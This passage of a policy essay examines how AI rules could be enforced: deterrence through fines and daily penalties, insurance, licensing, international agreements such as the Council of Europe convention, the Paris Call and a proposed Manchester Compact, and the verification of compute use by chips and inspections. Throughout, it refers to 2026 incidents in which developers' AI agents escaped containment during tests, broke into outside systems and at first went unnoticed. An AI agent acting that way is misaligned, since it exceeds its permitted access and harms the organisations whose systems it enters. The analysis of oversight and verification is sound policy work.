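Google's fine was a little under half the maximum, Meta's was just over a quarter and Apple's was about 1.5% of it. If the Commission fined the developer in the example in the same proportions, the fines would be roughly $270 million, $170 million and $9 million. The $270 million fine would deter the company only if it had at least a 37% chance of paying, and the $170 million fine only if that chance were at least about 60%. The $9 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay.

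For comparison, the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that an American price-fixing cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. Cartels are secret, but they overcharge customers, some of whom complain. If an AI company skips a test, there may be no one outside the company who notices.

Even a proven breach may not lead to payment. An EU court cancelled a separate €1.49 billion fine on Google in 2024, five years after the Commission imposed it. Delay also makes fines cheaper. If the developer in the example paid its $600 million fine after three years and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine would cost it about $450 million in today's money, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 16.7% to 22%.

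Investors have sometimes treated very large fines as affordable. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy, about 9% of its revenue the year before. Its shares rose when the news came out, probably because investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how the company could use people's data.

Penalties that grow until a company complies seem to work better, provided they are large. In early 2022 the Dutch competition authority charged Apple €5 million a week for refusing to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple was earning that much about every eight minutes. It let the penalties reach their limit of €50 million and made changes the authority accepted only later, when the authority was considering a new order with higher penalties.

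In 2025 Apple faced a much larger threat when the Commission fined it €500 million and could also have charged it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover, or more than $50 million a day, until it changed its App Store rules. Apple announced changes on the day of the deadline, though some app developers complained that its new fees undid much of the benefit. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the AI Act would be stronger with a daily penalty. The European Commission's text of Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment" but sets no rate.

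### Orders, lawsuits and reputation

Becker's f can include any punishment converted into money, and an order to withdraw a model could cost far more than a fine. Suppose the developer in the example makes a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or about $333 million a month. Losing that market for three months would cost it up to $1 billion, and a 10% chance of that loss would be enough to cancel the gain from early release. The loss would be smaller if the company could keep selling its older models.

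In Meta's data transfer case, the Irish authority fined the company €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the US within about five months. Meta had said that advertising to Facebook users in the EU brought in around 10% of its worldwide advertising revenue, roughly $11 billion a year, so the order put much more money at risk than the fine. Meta didn't lose that revenue, because a new agreement between the EU and the US made such transfers lawful again in July 2023.

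The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, notes that South Korea's ministry can order a suspension as well as a correction. But a company that disobeys apparently risks only the same small fine. Most large companies would obey anyway, because openly defying a government is bad for business, but the fine gives them little additional reason to.

Companies may also comply to avoid an investigation, which takes up the time of senior engineers and lawyers and can uncover other problems. The UK government says it wants a culture of compliance in which regulators do not need to keep imposing fines. The developers that talked to the AI Office early, and so avoided its August questions, may be an example. Avoiding an investigation matters most to companies that sell to governments and banks, because those customers ask about a supplier's legal record.

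The model fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic decided to let its agents break into other organisations. Penalties can still reduce accidents by making it worthwhile to spend more on containment and monitoring. But they also give a company a reason not to look very hard for escaped agents, since it may have to report any it finds. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by sparing the first cartel member that confesses. AI regulators could encourage reporting by punishing hidden incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

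A fine on a company also falls mainly on its shareholders, while the manager who rushed the release may have left with a bonus. Peers have therefore debated making executives personally liable under the cyber bill (SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). Personal penalties would probably get managers' attention, but could also make staff less willing to record doubts about a model.

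The newest laws, in New York and Illinois, give private parties no right to sue over violations, but victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law. A company like Hugging Face could claim the cost of repairing its systems, but it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and had been careless. Damages depend on the harm that happened, so they will usually be small when an agent does little damage, however dangerous the test was.

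### Why no fine can make good a catastrophe

Illinois's bill sets $1 billion in damage as one threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer that caused $1 billion in damage by breaking its own framework would pay the state at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.1% of the damage. Legislators could raise the maximum, but no fine can reverse deaths, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

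The second problem, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, distorts the company's decision before anything goes wrong. Suppose the early release in the example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and the company is worth $200 billion. The expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, ten times the company's gain. But bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and releasing the model still looks profitable. Neither a higher fine nor certain detection would change this.

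As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a very large one. The developer would then pay for its risk-taking while it still had the money. But judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a hundred or more.

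### Approval before release

If punishment afterwards can't be large enough to deter, a government can require companies to get approval first, as some campaigners in Britain want. The regulator would then not need to discover a breach after the damage was done. It could easily detect a public release without approval but not unapproved use inside the company, so a licence covering training or internal use would still need inspectors and heavy penalties.

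The most serious objection is that a regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every model, because the AISI directors warn that nobody can yet ensure a model behaves as intended. If the regulator accepted a lower standard, such as good containment and a set of passed tests, it would be approving models that might still be dangerous, and its approval might make the public trust them more.

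Approval would also be slow. Each month of delay would cost the example's developer $100 million, and users would have to wait for a product that is probably harmless. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them more for allowing a disaster than for delaying a benefit. These are good reasons to require approval only for the few most capable models, but weaker reasons to require none at all if the possible harm is much larger than the losses from waiting.

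### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require developers to insure against the harm their models could do. An insurer would charge a careless company more, so the company would pay for some of its risks straight away. The insurer could also demand inspections as a condition of cover, which would give an outsider a financial reason to judge the developer's safeguards accurately.

American nuclear reactor operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. The shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. This could be useful in AI, where competition discourages developers from doing so.

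But insurance has not covered the worst nuclear accidents. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima plant to have ¥120 billion of cover. After the 2011 disaster the operator had to pay more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times as much, and it survived only with government support. An AI catastrophe could be larger still. A fault in one model could also affect thousands of customers at once, the kind of loss insurers try hardest to avoid, and insurers have little past data for setting prices.

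A legal requirement to insure against every possible loss could amount to a ban, because no insurer would sell the policy. A requirement to insure losses up to a limit, perhaps a few billion dollars, is more practical. That insurance would cover break-ins like those of 2026 and many worse ones, but governments would still have to prevent the disasters that no company could pay for.

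## Whether countries can bind each other

British inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in California, so a British government that wants some control over American developers needs an agreement with the United States. Burnham hopes to get one through the G20 in 2027. Governments have opened a treaty on AI for signature, created two UN forums and issued many declarations, but at the start of December 2026 none of these legally bound any country.

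### What makes an agreement bind

A treaty binds a country only once that country ratifies it, which usually means getting approval at home after a minister has signed. The treaty's duties have to be precise enough for other countries to tell a breach from a difference of opinion, and those countries need a way to check compliance. A breach also has to have consequences, because no police force can make a government obey a treaty.

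The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, met all these conditions. Countries that ratified it had to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, in little more than a decade, and report their figures every year. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made staying outside expensive. Every country eventually joined. Checking was the weakest part, since governments supplied their own figures, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising when they should have been falling, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

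An AI treaty would also have to be applied to companies, because treaties bind states and companies own the models. In Britain, a treaty does not bind a company until Parliament puts it into law.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. By September 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). China has not signed it, and only the EU has ratified it (in May 2026).

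The convention comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. No EU country has signed separately, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. If four of them ratified in mid-December, the convention would come into force on 1 April 2027.

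Even then, the treaty would require little of frontier developers. Governments must apply its principles, such as transparency and accountability, to their own use of AI. For private companies, each country can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared it would meet the obligation through its AI Act, so ratification added few if any new duties for developers there.

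The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption would fit the events of 2026 better than the one in the EU's AI Act, which depends on whether a company has put a model on the market. An agent that breaks into a health database during a test could clearly interfere with people's privacy. But the convention would apply only if the country where the testing happens were a party, and the US has signed but not ratified it.

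Each party must set up an independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. If Britain ratified, critics could ask which British body has those powers over AI. Each party also reports on its progress to a conference of all the parties, first within two years and then periodically. The conference can make recommendations, and countries settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no international inspectors or penalties, and a country can leave at any time. SecurityWeek reported that Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called the text "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce it.

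### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. The panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence, but it is not allowed to tell them what to do, and it does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

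António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants these bodies to lead to something firmer. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

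Many governments are at least interested. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Finland's minister said the Barbados summit had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). But the summit's call to action mainly urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Such investment is what most UN members need from AI talks, but it would not restrict any developer.

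Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue his deadline. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are not binding. The Security Council can bind every member, but either the US or China can veto its decisions. A UN framework could still help countries agree on definitions and share incident reports, especially those with no frontier developer and no seat in smaller groups such as the G20.

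### The Paris Call

Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI eventually alerted Australia to the Medicare breach, so a promise to send alerts with no deadline would have changed little. If each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, an outside tester can only say whether the company met its own standard, much as under the companies' promises at the Seoul summit.

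The list of signatories could grow. The US joined an earlier Paris Call, on cyberspace, three years after President Macron launched it in 2018. But more signatures would not make the present text more precise, and it contains nothing for a parliament to ratify.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposal is more ambitious because the G20 includes both the US and China. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit that Britain will host in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

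1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with uses in science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

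Negotiators would have to turn these aims into duties. The first would be the hardest, because AISI's directors say nobody knows how to ensure that a model does what its developers intend. A country can't sensibly promise that result, but it could promise that its developers will test their containment and be able to shut agents down.

Countries could agree on incident reporting much more easily. They could, for example, require a developer to tell its own government within 72 hours of learning that an agent has entered an outside system, and require that government to warn the affected country within another 24. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion for more than two days. Countries adopted the convention five months later, and it came into force the following month. It needed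 only three states to accept it before taking effect, and it didn't require any country to give up a reactor.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. If those standards include specific tests, deadlines and rights of access, governments will have most of a year to debate concrete terms. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which might help those that would otherwise have to rely on developers' own claims.

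The main obstacle is the G20's existing position. On 2 September, in North Carolina, its ministers issued a statement calling on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The US had used the meeting to press for a hands-off approach and no new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The ministers also agreed principles under which international cooperation is "voluntary" and governments should apply existing rules before making new ones (G20, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the meeting "a historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial*, 2026).

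Britain was part of that consensus. Three weeks later, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Hours earlier at the Assembly, Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

The two G20 texts leave Burnham some room. The ministers allowed for international discussions and accepted new regulation where existing law cannot deal with something novel. An agent that escapes during a developer's own tests is a good example. Countries could also adopt a common standard through their own laws without giving up sovereignty. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the Compact or accept it only after negotiators had removed every duty. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the September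 meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). China might therefore support common rules but prefer to negotiate them outside the G20.

Even a successful Manchester summit would normally produce a political declaration, which countries don't ratify. To make its commitments binding, governments would have to negotiate a treaty or write them into their own laws.

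### Whether a global deal must come first

Burnham prefers that countries write common principles into their own laws, and compares this with what governments did after the 2008 financial crisis. G20 leaders agreed on principles, and a committee of central bankers and regulators in Basel turned them into numerical rules. Banks had to fund at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets with the safest kind of shareholders' money, up from 2%. The Basel rules have no legal force of their own, so each country wrote them into its law. The committee checks members' laws and publishes the results.

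The Basel rules are an encouraging precedent because they made banks safer without a treaty. But every large economy already had bank supervisors who could demand a bank's records, and the US wanted the new rules because the crisis had started there. Few governments have such supervisors for AI, and the US president opposes the project. The Basel process was also slow. At the end of 2025, the US had still not adopted the last part of the rules, which the committee had agreed in 2017.

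Some people favour waiting for a global deal partly because they worry that a country acting alone will lose research or access to models. Countries that legislate separately may also end up with incompatible laws that each is reluctant to change. A common standard would avoid both problems and cost companies less to follow.

Countries often gain influence by legislating first. The US banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers that already faced rules then had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. Similarly, New York and Illinois have borrowed from California's AI law. A government with a law in force also knows which definitions work and how much compliance costs. Britain, by contrast, will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that no British law requires.

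Britain is a smaller market than the EU or California, so fewer companies would adopt its rules worldwide. But Britain will need a statute even if the Compact succeeds, and ministers could start drafting one now.

Whether Britain should wait for a global deal depends on the rule. A global deal makes sense for a cap on training or a long pause. But Britain could pass a duty to report incidents or to give AISI access while the talks continue, then amend it to match whatever the G20 agrees. The delay to its domestic bill is therefore hard to justify for these simpler duties.

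### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the US and China did agree on limits. Each would worry that the other was cheating, and what they would have to check depends on what they had promised:

- **To train no model above a certain size,** inspectors would need to know how many chips each developer has and what it used them for.
- **To test models before release,** they would need the test records, and proof that the tested model is the one on sale.
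- **To contain agents and report escapes,** they would need the developer's internal logs.
- **To keep people in charge of AI research,** they would need to know what thousands of agents inside each company do all day.

Chips are the easiest of these to check. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, nearly all of which come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Software is much harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

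Inspectors who count a country's AI chips can estimate the most computation it could do. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days. If inspectors knew of only 10,000 of those chips because the rest were hidden, they could conclude that the run would take most of a year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

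Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look much like one used to train a new model, and in 2026 Anthropic trained some of its leading models with less than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would therefore need information from inside the machines, which developers will not want to share with a rival country.

Researchers have proposed using chips to verify agreements on AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. A developer would keep a log of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of it to check that the log matched the chips' records. The inspector would also need to track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't use unregistered ones. Nobody has yet shown that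 such a system would withstand a government determined to defeat it. It would be better at detecting forbidden training than at finding an AI agent that had escaped.

In October Narayan told Parliament that reducing AI risks might increasingly depend on whether outsiders can verify "important claims" about how companies develop and run their systems. He said the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help. That expertise includes Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones. But Narayan announced no budget, deadline or technical plan. A verification system would take years to design and more years to get into enough chips, so it is unlikely to be ready for a deal in November 2027.

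### What missile inspections achieved

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side's inspectors watched the other burn, crush or blow up its missiles, and visited bases at short notice to look for hidden ones.

For 13 years each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray what came out. They could confirm that a missile was legal without seeing its full design. Verification hardware for AI would similarly let a developer prove something about a model without handing the model over.

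The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the US withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Withdrawal was the main penalty available under the treaty, and it freed both countries to build the missiles again. Inspections worked well while both governments wanted the treaty, but they couldn't make either government stay in it.

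An AI agreement would be harder to inspect than a missile treaty. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed, but a developer who deletes a model may have kept a copy. Two governments could ban a whole class of missiles because missiles have no commercial use. Chips are mostly used for ordinary business, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. The models also belong to private companies, which would worry about inspectors passing their secrets to competitors. The missile talks took six years even without these problems.

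Missile inspectors were also looking for things the other government knew about and might be hiding. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each failed at first to notice some of their own agents' break-ins. The US government could have honestly reported everything its developers had told it and still been wrong. An AI agreement would therefore have to require developers to monitor their own agents properly, as well as letting inspectors check the results.
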